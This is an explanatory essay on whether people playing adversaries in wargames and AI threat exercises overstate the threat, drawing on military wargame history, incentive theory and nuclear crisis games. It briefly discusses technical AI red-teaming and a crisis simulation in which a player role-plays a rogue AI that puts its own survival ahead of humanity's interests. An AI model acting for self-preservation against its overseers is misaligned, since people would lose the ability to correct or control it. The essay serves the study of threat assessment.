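# Do role-players and red teams exaggerate the adversary in AI threat exercises?

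## What does it mean to overstate an adversary in an exercise?

Armed forces, governments and companies use exercises to prepare for events they can't safely try out. In many, someone plays an adversary, such as a rival state or a criminal gang, and the adversary's actions shape what everyone else learns. The people playing this role may have more to gain from a daring, clever move than from the dull one a real attacker would pick. If so, exercises could leave their sponsors with an inflated idea of the threat.

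In an invented example, eight officials play a national crisis committee, and two other people play a gang that extorts money from companies and has recently acquired a capable AI model. On the third turn, the gang breaks into four regional electricity operators in one night, blacks out all four, and floods the local news with fake video of the energy minister ordering an evacuation. The umpire allows it. The committee spends the afternoon on the consequences, and everyone agrees that it was the best move of the day.

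Nobody in the room can tell from the move alone whether it was realistic. They would want to know whether a gang of that size, with that model, could get into even one grid operator, and whether it could keep four intrusions secret and on schedule. They would also want to know whether people who live off ransoms would risk being pursued by a whole country's security services, whether any gang has tried something like this, and how often such attempts succeed.

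### The exercises and the people in them

The invented exercise borrows from two formats, one of which is the wargame. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how military games fail, follows the game designer Peter Perla in defining a wargame as a model of warfare that uses no real forces and in which opposing players' decisions change the course of events, which in turn affects their next decisions. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO Allied Command Transformation, widens this to any conflict or competition in which people make decisions, meet some friction and face the consequences.

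In the other format, the tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and the participants discuss the problems it raises, according to the US *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the federal guidance for such events. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one held in July 2026 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

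Military games name the sides by colour, a habit that spread in the United States through Cold War simulations, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Blue is the friendly side, Red is the adversary, and White is the team of umpires who run the exercise. White adjudicates, which means deciding whether a move is possible and what it achieves. Adjudication can rest on expert judgement, a computer model, fixed rules or a consensus among the players. Weuve and colleagues list preventing physically unrealistic actions among the umpires' duties. That test is fairly narrow. An extortion gang may be physically able to black out four grid operators but have no reason to do it, and an umpire who checks only whether a move is physically possible will allow it.

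The adversary, or red, can be played, meaning that a participant chooses its moves during the exercise, or scripted, meaning that the designers wrote its moves in advance. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, covers two scripted kinds of tabletop. In the simplest, the scenario stays fixed, and in a more advanced one, players receive pre-written messages that change it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes the Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a scenario they were given. Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, leaves much more to the participants. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 runs of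 the game over four years.

Many exercises fall between a scripted and a played adversary, because the director often constrains Red so that the game meets its objectives. The distinction still helps locate the source of an exaggeration. Designers write a scripted adversary's moves weeks ahead and could check each one against evidence. With a played adversary, the exaggeration arises during the exercise, from the moves that players choose and umpires allow.

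"Red team" is a more ambiguous term. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses it only for a group that challenges an organisation's own plans and assumptions, and calls the people who take on the adversary's viewpoint a red cell. In AI, the phrase usually refers to a technical red team, which attacks a real system, such as a language model, to find its weaknesses. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, without mentioning an adversary. A cybersecurity red team tries to emulate an actual attack, but CSET reports that some experts consider coaxing a chatbot into bad behaviour closer to stress-testing software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that the hunt for flaws in single models has displaced the critical thinking for which red teaming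 began. A technical red team that breaks a model has found a real flaw, but that doesn't show that any criminal would find the same flaw or bother to use it.

### Five dimensions of overstatement

Overstatement is a gap between the moves that adversaries make in exercises and the moves that real adversaries of the same kind would make in the same position. The kind has to match because comparing a played gang with a real intelligence service would tell us little about gangs. The position has to match because most exercises start with a crisis already under way. A Red that attacks in a game about a war hasn't overstated the chance of war, since how likely the opening scenario is and how the adversary behaves within it are separate questions.

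A single spectacular move by Red doesn't show that an exercise overstates the adversary, unless the move is impossible. Real adversaries occasionally do spectacular things, so a Red that never did would also be inaccurate. The evidence has to come from how often Red does things compared with real adversaries, and these frequencies can be wrong along at least five dimensions.

Capability is what the adversary has the skill, money, equipment and access to do. Most of the guesswork in the invented exercise is about capability, since the players had to decide how much an AI model adds to what an ordinary gang can do.

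Coordination is how many things the adversary can do together, on time and without mistakes. It is easy to overstate because a Red player can order four simultaneous break-ins in one sentence without working out whether the adversary could carry them out. Planners also overestimate their own side's coordination. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month British wargame of a war between Germany and France, with the transport worked out in detail. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days.

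Willingness to take risks concerns an adversary's choices, and American decision-makers famously underestimated Japan's before Pearl Harbor. They knew from intelligence reports that Japan's leaders considered an attack on the United States risky and doubted that they could win a long war, so they inferred that Japan wouldn't attack. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the case to illustrate the harm of misreading how an adversary weighs risk. Such misreadings often come from mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as one would oneself. Mirror-imaging can make a Red player too timid or too bold, depending on the player.

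Novelty is how often the adversary does something unprecedented. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that its games had rehearsed the war with Japan so thoroughly that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. This was a recollection, offered to the institution that had run the games, so it is weak evidence of how good they were, but it does give one clear example of a real adversary being more inventive than the played ones.

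The last dimension, the rate of success, depends on the umpires and their models at least as much as on Red. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College recalls a large student game in which Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff found that Blue's tactical aircraft were only 25 percent effective at night in the computer model, because its author had written that part before night-vision goggles came into use. This made Red look stronger than it should have, even though no Red player had done anything bold.

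A Red can be accurate on one of these dimensions and far off on another. The invented figures below compare 100 attacks by gangs in exercises with 100 attacks by real gangs of the same kind.

| What the gang does | Exercises | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Uses purpose-built tools (capability) | 30 | 30 |
| Hits several targets in one night (coordination) | 20 | 5 |
| Picks a target sure to bring in the security services (willingness to take risks) | 40 | 10 |
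| Uses a method nobody has seen before (novelty) | 3 | 6 |
| Gets what it wanted (success) | 50 | 50 |

These exercise gangs have the right tools and succeed at the right overall rate, but they are four times as coordinated and four times as reckless as real gangs, and only half as inventive. Calling them "exaggerated" or "realistic" means very little unless the dimension is named.

Exercises can overstate the adversary even in rows where the figures match. Suppose 16 of the 20 multi-target attacks (80 percent) succeeded in the exercises, but only 1 of 5 (20 percent) did in reality. The success row would still show 50 for both if the simpler attacks did somewhat worse in the exercises than in reality. But the exercises would exaggerate how often the spectacular attacks succeed, and those are the ones people remember.

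### What the exercise is for

Whether such a gap is a mistake depends on what the sponsor wants from the exercise. Military doctrine usually separates games that train their players from games that produce information for others. NATO Allied Command Transformation calls these learning and analytic wargames. For judging an adversary, analytic games must be further divided into those that forecast what the adversary will do and those that test whether a plan would survive if the adversary took a particular action.

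If the exercise with the four blacked-out grid operators was a forecast, the move implies that gangs of this kind do such things, which is false if they hardly ever do. A ministry that believed it might spend its money preparing for simultaneous blackouts and neglect the single-site extortion it will actually face. If the exercise was a stress test, the move is a way to check whether the recovery plan works when four operators fail together. The result is useful even if the event is very unlikely, as long as it could happen and nobody later mistakes the test for a prediction. This is the basic case for deliberate exaggeration, and the UK Ministry of Defence accordingly lets umpires raise or lower the level of threat.

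As in stress-testing, a hard opponent can be the right one for training, because the players need practice under pressure. But the UK Ministry of Defence warns that a game that overstates or understates the effect of some factor can teach false lessons. Officials who have trained only against brilliant gangs may learn to look for the wrong signs. Under the American guidance, a scenario should be "plausible, realistic, and challenging", but making it more challenging will sometimes make it less plausible or realistic.

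The British and NATO handbooks both state that wargames are not predictive; a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. The UK Ministry of Defence nonetheless lists forecasting an adversary's future actions among the jobs of a red cell. People also tend to reuse results for other purposes after the exercise, and Rubel observes that senior readers of a game report mostly can't tell which findings rest on an umpire's shortcut. After the news site Axios reported in October 2026 that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major AI-related attack, Lawson (2026) argued in *The Day After 2* that news media treat such a scenario as itself evidence of the threat. This is a critic's argument and not a measurement of what readers believe, but treating a stress test as a forecast, as Lawson describes, would turn a legitimate exaggeration into an error.

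### Why the gap is hard to measure

The invented table had a column of real-world data, but little or no such data exists for the threats that most worry the sponsors of AI exercises.

The absence of a kind of attack from the record is only weak evidence that an exercise featuring it overstates the adversary. If 60 gangs were in a position to black out several grid operators at once, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of doing it, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none did. So a set of exercises in which 4 percent of gangs do it wouldn't clearly contradict a record of 60 gangs and no such attacks. The 60 cases may also be poor comparisons, since most of those gangs had no capable AI model, and the record leaves out attackers who gave up early or whom nobody noticed.

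Data from exercises are also sparse. If Red makes a certain move in one of four games, the underlying rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. More runs help only when someone chooses Red's moves afresh each time, because repeating a scripted scenario adds Blue responses but no new evidence about Red. Games also compress time. Rubel describes games that must finish in a fixed number of days, so umpires skip ahead to the next phase and assume the decisions that would have filled the interval. A gang's three attacks in an afternoon of play may represent three attacks over two years, so counting its moves per turn would exaggerate how often it attacks.

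Some parts of the gap are easier to measure than others. Researchers can test capability without waiting for an attack by giving people a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task and recording how far they get. They have no such test for the gang's willingness to take risks, so they have to rely on how similar groups have behaved or on what people who know such groups well expect them to do.

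## Why would someone playing the adversary choose a dramatic move?

A Red player who has to decide how much risk a gang would accept usually has little evidence, so the player's own motives can influence the decision. Boredom, the wish to win, an audience of senior people, the hope of another invitation or a sense of duty towards Blue could each lead the player to choose a dramatic move, especially if nobody will check afterwards whether it was accurate. Most of what is known about these motives comes from people who have run or played in military games.

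### Boredom and the wish to win

The most systematic account is *Wargame Pathologies*. Weuve and colleagues wrote it at the Naval War College and at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, after long discussions by email and in meetings about games they had seen fail. They used game-design theory to sort the failures, but concede that their approach isn't strictly scientific. Their list is good evidence that experienced people have noticed these problems, but it includes no estimate of how often any of them occurs.

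They write that bored players tend to get into mischief. Some want to "stir things up", others step out of their roles or refuse to play, and they often get the players next to them to join in. Players who feel that their decisions make no difference behave in much the same way. This applies to Blue as well as Red, and the mischief needn't be dramatic. Boredom could explain why the two people playing the extortion gang blacked out four grid operators after two quiet turns, but it could equally have led them to spend the third turn reading email.

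There is more historical evidence for the wish to win. Rosenberg, in *Being "Red"* (1988), recalls that officers at the Naval War College used to treat games as personal contests in which winning mattered more than anything else. In 1976 the Navy sent a dedicated intelligence team to the college to play the Soviet side, partly to end these contests and partly to counter mirror-imaging.

Students still played Red in the first Global War Games, the college's 1979–1983 series on worldwide war. According to a history of the series quoted in Dale Rielage's *War Gaming Must Get Red Right* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2017), these students concentrated on Blue's known weaknesses and ignored Red's limitations. At the strategic level, they attempted operations that the assessors thought highly unlikely in reality. This is close to a direct observation of players overstating both Red's capability and its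 willingness to take risks, although it is a retrospective judgement and not a count of moves. The same students had a "rigid, deterministic style" at the tactical level, so they exaggerated Red without being inventive.

Weuve and colleagues warn that umpires (White) who play the adversary (Red) may also forget whom they are working for and start "playing to win" in inappropriate ways. This is especially awkward because their own team decides whether their moves succeed.

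Real adversaries want to win too, but winning the game can differ from getting what the adversary wants. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) gives the example of a game about de-escalating a war, where players win by escalating because of how the game is designed. The players of the extortion gang have a similar problem. The gang wants to make money and stay out of prison, whereas its players will go home that evening whatever happens.

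A player determined to win may also choose a move that is unrealistic but dull. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computerised training game with his radars off until he saw the computer switch from two-minute to thirty-second turns. He knew from the switch that missiles were on their way, a warning no real captain would get, so he turned on the radars and fired at them.

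### Senior observers and repeat invitations

Reports from military games mostly suggest that Red is less likely to show off when important people are in the room. *Wargame Pathologies* describes observers as an inhibiting influence, because players often change their behaviour when they think officials from their own command, service or agency are watching. Players may also hold back when they know the game report will circulate widely, so most professional military games have a rule against attributing remarks to individuals.

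Downes-Martin sums up players' private objectives as gaining the approval of their boss or community and not irritating either. His example of the second is "don't let the carriers be sunk". He also describes players who use a game to show that their own service's favourite weapon or procedure is better than anyone else's. This would lead players to exaggerate, but what they exaggerated would depend on what their community wants to promote.

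An audience might still encourage drama if it has come to be impressed and has no power over Red's career, as at a morning's exercise for legislators. This is an inference, since the practitioners were writing about officers whose superiors might be watching.

The theory about invitations is that organisers remember the player who made the day exciting and invite that person back. The limited evidence doesn't support it. *War Games Are Fake*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, relays a claim that officers' careers end when they play the enemy cleverly and win. The claim is hearsay, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

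Ian Sullivan, a civilian intelligence official with the US Army, gets asked back to wargames. He played in twelve in five years and commanded Red in nine, according to *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024). He believes that a Red commander who can't explain the adversary's thinking to Blue with tact and good humour can ruin a game. If organisers agree, they select for good manners and clear explanations at least as much as for daring.

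### The duty to give Blue a hard fight

Captain William McCarty-Little, who introduced wargaming to the Naval War College in the 1880s, wanted "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", and Red players still quote him. According to a short StrategyPage commentary (2003), which gives no evidence, Red teams consider themselves failures if they don't break Blue's plan. Sullivan takes the milder view that Red exists so that Blue can learn, and that it has to fight with the adversary's real capabilities and doctrine.

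Even a Red this conscientious can be too strong, because it gets more practice than Blue. Sullivan's players fight the same possible wars over and over, while many Blue players are carrying out their war plans for the first time. During one game, observers from the Office of the Secretary of Defense asked him how much better he was than the real Red would be. He answered that his team probably was better, because it understood Blue as well as it understood Red, and that he could have taken over as Blue commander on the spot.

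This is one commander's flattering opinion of his own team, with no real war to compare it against. The mechanism is believable, though, and involves no showmanship. Red might make only moves that the adversary would try, but time them better and succeed more often than a real adversary could.

Rosenberg describes a more mundane source of Red's extra coordination. Blue always had far more computer terminals than Red, so fewer people ran Red, and they had fewer problems of command and communication. But the shortage also made the threat look smaller, because Red couldn't present Soviet air operations at full scale.

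### When nobody checks the move

Players seldom find out whether a move was accurate, because most of the wars they simulate never happen. Even the Navy's dedicated team, which drew on several intelligence agencies, sometimes had to make a quick "best military judgment" when Blue did something unexpected. Rosenberg reports that this left its members uneasy, because they thought they might have found the answer if they'd had time to look. In the essay reprinted by Weuve and colleagues, Rubel describes umpires who let a Marine brigade join its equipment at sea although nobody had shown that this was possible. Unless umpires write down such assumptions, an analyst can't later discount the results.

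The existing checks are mostly weak. In an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, two wargamers say that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed hadn't adequately accounted for errors and biases or run enough control baselines. In *Wargaming and red-teaming*, a RAND Europe slide presentation, Zwarts proposes replacing statements such as "this is what I think they would do" with after-action reports on the enemy.

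NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes one exception, a game on the defence of the Arctic in which an AI system played Russia. Afterwards, NATO defence attachés and outside specialists on Russia assessed whether its behaviour was plausible. They could offer only expert opinion, but that still provided some check for implausible moves.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why a missing check matters even when someone means well. In their multitask model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one accurately. The worker puts effort into each task until the reward for doing a little more no longer justifies the extra effort. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a larger reward for the measured task makes the worker do less of the other, even though nobody penalises it. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends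 on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

Everyone in an exercise can tell whether a move is interesting by how people react, but hardly anyone can tell whether it is realistic. Someone playing the adversary therefore gets a reward for spending time thinking up a striking attack, but not for finding out whether a gang could carry it out.

The same logic applies to the choice between moves. Suppose a Red player scores each possible move out of 10 for realism and out of 10 for interest. The player then values the move at *w* × realism + (1 − *w*) × interest, where *w* is the weight on realism, between 0 and 1. The scores below are invented.

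| The gang's move | Realism | Interest | Value if *w* = 0.7 | Value if *w* = 0.5 | Value if *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypts one company's billing records for ransom | 9 | 2 | **6.9** | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Breaks into one grid operator and threatens a blackout | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | **6.0** | 5.4 |
| Blacks out four grid operators in one night | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.0 | **7.4** |

This player chooses the ransom if *w* is above 0.6, the threat if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the fourfold blackout if it is below 0.4. When *w* falls from 0.41 to 0.39, the realism of the chosen move drops from 7 to 1, so a slightly more appreciative audience could lead the player to choose a very different move. The player still cares about realism at 0.39 and may not notice having given any up.

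How low *w* falls in practice is unknown, and it depends on more than the room's reaction. An intelligence analyst may take professional pride in accuracy. Sullivan says that playing Red made him a better analyst, which playing an unrealistic adversary would hardly have done. Holmström and Milgrom also found that an employer may do best to pay a flat wage, with no bonus for the measured task, if the worker would do some of both the measured and unmeasured tasks anyway. That fits a salaried Red player fairly well, but it fits a technical red-teamer who earns a bounty for each flaw much less well.

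### What the host seems to want

The nearest experimental evidence comes from psychology and doesn't involve adversaries. Martin Orne, an American psychiatrist, argued in 1962 that people who take part in an experiment try to work out its purpose and then behave as they think a good participant would. He called the cues they use demand characteristics. In one trial, he gave people a stack of 2,000 sheets of additions, told them to keep working, and said he would return eventually. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up.

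In 1964 Orne and Karl Scheibe tested the effect of the cues more directly. Twenty people, in two groups of ten, each spent four hours alone in the same ordinary room. The experimenters took medical histories from the people in one group, showed them a tray of emergency drugs and pointed out a panic button. They told the other group that it was only a comparison group. The first group showed more of the symptoms that people associate with sensory deprivation.

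An exercise is full of such cues, from the scenario's title to a facilitator who urges Red to be creative. A player who takes them as a request for drama may provide it without expecting a reward. But reporting odd sensations in a quiet room is different from choosing a strategy, and the effect doesn't appear everywhere. In a 2019 study, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told survey respondents what the researchers expected to find, and the answers hardly changed.

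Orne's idea implies that Red will do whatever the host seems to want. That may not be a bold move, because the hosts of military games often want Blue to win.

### Pressures that make Red too weak

Downes-Martin (2014) writes in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* that sponsors too often come to a game director with a half-formed solution or an answer they already want to promote. He considers it a conflict of interest for them to influence the design. Insiders writing in War on the Rocks make a similar complaint about Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise. They say that when independent analysts recommended scrapping the concepts the exercise was meant to test, the sponsoring command got rid of the analysts and had its own people provide more favorable answers.

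In slides from the Naval War College (2001), anonymous Red players in the Global 2001 game complained that the design favoured Blue. They said that Blue began with helpful political assumptions and unrealistic technology, and that Red's conventional tactics became almost irrelevant. Red's use of human shields, however, created serious political dilemmas for Blue. These complaints come from the disadvantaged side and may be one-sided, but they suggest that weakening Red can itself lead to dramatic moves, because shocking options may be the only ones that still work.

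Some designs leave out the adversary's best move. Rosenberg notes that many of the smaller naval games started after the Soviet Union had already attacked, and that the scenario never made this attack devastating enough to prevent a response, because that would have ended the game before it began. Soviet planners attached great importance to the first salvo, and Blue's officers could easily have come away underestimating it.

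Blue can also dismiss a move after Red makes it. Sullivan says wargamers have plenty of stories about Blue players who insisted that a move "would never happen" or that Red had cheated. In *An Open Letter to the U.S. Navy from Red* (Proceedings, 2017), a naval magazine piece written in the adversary's voice, Red sits along the back wall when the results are presented and rarely has an honest conversation with anyone. A Red player who expects this treatment may well avoid contentious moves.

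Other Reds are weak because the players don't know enough about the adversary. Weuve and colleagues warn against both mirror-imaging and rigid adherence to the enemy's accepted doctrine, and recommend special preparation for anyone who plays Red. Nimitz praised war games for anticipating the strategy and logistics of the war with Japan, but Japanese night fighting and torpedoes still surprised the US Navy at the tactical level. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Rielage blames the way American officers had played Japan, using the Japanese navy's equipment as they themselves would have used it.

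Rielage saw the same thing in his own time. American naval officers tended to underplay the threat from coastal cruise missiles, treating them as long-range artillery, because almost none of them had used a modern one. He also describes Red in most War College games as a "pickup team" of specialists who had rarely worked together. Sometimes a senior but inexperienced member used rank and force of personality to drive the game to a questionable outcome, which could make Red either too strong or too weak.

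Lack of knowledge is an even bigger problem when the adversary is supposed to be cleverer than any human. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing a rogue AI in a simulation based on AI 2027, a forecast of extremely fast AI progress. He calls it "maybe the most interesting role", and that appeal might tempt a player to overdo it. The organisers had him roll dice for the AI's values, so he couldn't choose a motive for effect, and he got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He still had to invent its plans, which he thought were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's.

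## Do wargame players go further than real adversaries would?

A Red player's motives can lead to moves that are too bold or too timid, and we can't tell from the motives alone which happens more often. The obvious test is to compare Red's moves in games with what real adversaries did in the same position, but hardly anyone has done this. The next best evidence comes from old games about nuclear crises, two newer games that researchers ran many times, and a set of experiments that compared role-players' decisions with real ones.

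### Three crises in Europe

In the early 1960s RAND ran three games for the US Air Force about crises in Europe later that decade. Blue played the United States, Red played the Soviet Union, and the umpires played every other country. The games lasted from two afternoons to two weeks. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, compared the play with real crises and concluded that Red had been unusually stubborn, because the Soviet Union had never persisted in a crisis as much as Red did. They didn't rule out that it might in future.

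They were less sure about violence. They thought a real crisis might escalate much more slowly, because governments have more diplomatic options at each step. But they left open whether it would stop at a lower level, since both superpowers had so much at stake in Europe.

Red was stubborn because it tended to answer Blue's moves with equivalent ones, and Averch and Lavin thought this tit-for-tat was more common in the games than in history. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Soviet Union didn't respond to American pressure by putting pressure on Berlin, as it might have if it had been playing tit-for-tat. The Red teams were willing to settle for small political gains, yet they kept escalating until the risk was out of proportion to anything they could win.

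Averch and Lavin give explanations other than showing off. Red's job was easy because it only had to respond to Blue's attempts to restore the earlier situation. Red's players rarely argued about what to do because they couldn't reproduce the values of Soviet leaders and had no assigned roles within a Soviet government. Blue's players argued about escalation more than about anything else.

The games also made it hard to back down. Red and Blue could exchange only formal notes and hotline messages, which all passed through the umpires. Ambassadors could not talk privately, and governments had no unofficial go-betweens they could later disown. A diplomatic note without a military move therefore tended to look weak. Blue would try a few small steps, decide that Red would match whatever it did, and then take a much larger step without testing Red's intentions further.

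In one game, the umpires prolonged the crisis. The Red team, playing the Soviet Union, heard that an important smaller country was wavering in its loyalties and told the umpires that Red was ready to accept Blue's terms. The umpires then changed that country's behaviour so that the game could continue. Anyone reading the record would see a Soviet Union that refused to give in, although the Red players had decided to yield.

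Averch and Lavin were judging games that their own colleagues had designed and played, and they give no count of moves. Three games with overlapping players are also a small sample. Still, they compared a played adversary directly with the real one, and their comparison supports the charge of exaggeration on one trait, willingness to take risks. To correct this, they suggested putting specialists on the Soviet Union in the Red team and imitating the Soviet bureaucracy, which would give Red some internal opposition.

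### Mathematicians and social scientists

RAND had already tried something close to the first remedy in the mid-1950s, when two of its divisions built rival simulations of world politics, both called the Cold War Game. Emery (2021) reconstructed them from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*.

The mathematicians wanted a game that could test strategies scientifically, so they tried to keep human judgement out of the play. Between them, the players managed 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and moved pegs on a board. Nuclear attacks did fixed percentages of damage. One kind of hydrogen-bomb attack, for example, destroyed half the target's capital and 30 percent of its population. The players used nuclear weapons readily. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union opened by bombing each other, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied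 both. The final round ended in atomic war after about two simulated years.

The social scientists thought this was absurd and designed a slower game with almost no fixed moves. Players proposed actions in writing, and referees could reject any that a government couldn't realistically take. A separate group played "nature", which supplied famines, deaths of leaders and other events outside any government's control. The division ran the game four times in 1955 and 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the runs. The last one lasted a month and involved 13 people, including three senior American diplomats.

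The Soviet team in that last run, a diplomat and two of RAND's social scientists, was told to do what they thought the Soviet government would do. They chose to modernise their forces while pursuing a "peaceful" foreign policy, and avoided "sensationally aggressive moves". This caused Blue a lot of trouble. The European members of NATO didn't want to pay for more weapons against an adversary that was behaving so well, and the alliance began to question its whole strategy for a war in Europe. Red's restraint probably gave the other players a more realistic problem than another exchange of hydrogen bombs would have.

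Emery argues that players behaved differently because the realistic game engaged their emotions and moral intuitions, while the abstract one let them treat mass death as a percentage. Participants' accounts offer some support for this. One player, W. P. Davison, recalled a crushing sense of responsibility and noticed that people who had called for bold policies in lectures and articles became cautious once they had to make the decisions.

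But the two games also differed in almost every other way, including their players, length, rules and purpose. Emery acknowledges that the mathematicians' players may not have taken their game seriously, or may have been deliberately testing its limits. The social scientists' players may also have held back out of fear of retaliation rather than moral feeling, although Emery thinks that can't explain the whole difference. The safest conclusion is that players will probably make more catastrophic moves in a game where such a move takes a few seconds, has known consequences and needs no justification than in one where they must write it down and defend it to a sceptical referee.

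### Officials playing their own government

The social scientists' design spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and from there into government. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, many of which included senior officials as players. Emery reports that only two of these games involved any use of nuclear weapons.

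Pauly also examined the reasons players gave for holding back. According to Ludvik's review of the study, *Article Review 120* (2019), players cited fear of retaliation in twelve games, said nuclear weapons weren't needed or wouldn't work in nine, worried about their country's reputation in eight, and raised moral objections in only three. In one game, the designers made small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could, but the players still saw no good use for them.

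Ludvik accepts the main finding but has doubts about the details. He thinks the choice of which reason to record is debatable in roughly a quarter of cases. He also points out that restraint means little unless the scenario gave players some temptation to use nuclear weapons. The study's appendix lists the first game only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stood aside, the absence of nuclear weapons would not be surprising.

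Even without these doubts, we could learn little about Red from the study, because it mostly covers Americans deciding what America should do. A State Department official playing the US government knows how allies would react to a nuclear attack, cares how they react, and will still be working with the other players next week. The same official playing the Soviet Union knows much less about such reactions and has no loyalty to the country whose cities are at risk. We can't tell from Pauly's numbers whether the official would stay cautious after changing sides, although the Soviet team in the social scientists' game was cautious.

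The choice of players seems to matter. Pauly found that officials were much more cautious than undergraduates in similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. An exercise that fills its Red team with whoever is available may therefore get a bolder adversary than one that recruits people who have held real responsibility.

### A crisis played by 115 teams

Most wargames happen once, so nobody can tell which results came from the scenario and which came from the people. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) addressed this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* by giving the same crisis to 115 teams, 580 players in all. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power called Our State. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength, Other State, stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and declares the region its own. In the second, more intense scenario,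 Other State invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly gave each team a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither, and varied nothing else. The exploit let a team hack into the enemy's nuclear command system, which would probably prevent the enemy from launching. The vulnerability meant that the enemy could do the same to the team.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
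|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 percent did in the second. The 115 teams were divided among four groups, so each percentage is based on a few dozen teams at most, and the 21 percent represents only a handful. Even so, it is clear enough that the teams with an advantage went furthest, whereas many scholars had expected frightened teams to strike first.

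Like Pauly's officials, these players were deciding for their own side. Other State was scripted and could not respond to the teams, so the results can't show whether people playing it would have been too aggressive. The game is still evidence of how players treat a capability whose limits nobody has specified. Just over 30 percent of the teams without the exploit included an attack on the enemy's nuclear command system in their plans for the second scenario, and many made it the centre of the plan. They had no information suggesting that they had such a weapon or that it would work.

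The game also had no umpire to stop them, because Schneider and her co-authors left out adjudication so that they could compare teams directly. That was sensible for an experiment, but in an ordinary exercise, a Red team that gave itself a powerful hacking tool in the same way would be overstating the adversary's capability, even if it had no wish to be dramatic. The players seem to have sincerely believed that such attacks were available and effective. Schneider and her co-authors call this overconfidence, and note that players tended to overrate the exploit and underrate the vulnerability, although the briefing described the two in nearly identical words.

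Groups sometimes restrained their boldest members. One player reported that the team had "overruled and impeached" its head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A Red cell of one or two people, like the pair playing the extortion gang, has nobody to restrain it.

### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies and MIT ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028 15 times, with 85 participants in total (*Confronting Armageddon*, Cancian, 2024). Members of the US intelligence community played China, according to Matthew Cancian, one of the game's designers, in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

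Players used nuclear weapons in 8 of the 15 games. In seven of these, the Chinese team used them first, typically firing between 12 and 30, because its invasion was failing and it thought defeat might bring down the Communist Party. In the eighth, an American team used them because it wrongly believed it was losing. Three games ended with attacks on cities and a general nuclear war.

Eight out of 15 is far more than Pauly's 2 out of 26, and the gap is too large to plausibly be luck. But the Taiwan game gave its players a different task, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people are more reckless when they play a foreign country. The players were operational commanders who could recommend nuclear use or a settlement, and the designers kept political considerations to a minimum to study the military logic. The report warns against inferring a probability of nuclear use from the results.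 Matthew Cancian adds that real political leaders might restrain nuclear use, or might use the weapons differently.

China teams were also more likely to face defeat, because the rules for conventional combat tended to give China early success followed by heavy losses to its amphibious fleet. They faced defeat on Taiwan in 12 of the 15 games, and seven of those 12 teams chose nuclear weapons. Only two American teams came to believe that they were losing. One used nuclear weapons and the other accepted a bad settlement. Two teams are far too few to establish that losing teams on both sides used nuclear weapons at the same rate, but there is no sign here that playing China made people more reckless, and the fear of losing may explain most of the difference in nuclear use.

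The China teams were also selective. Only one attacked Japan with nuclear weapons, and most considered such an attack equivalent to attacking the United States. Players who just wanted the biggest possible event would probably have been less selective.

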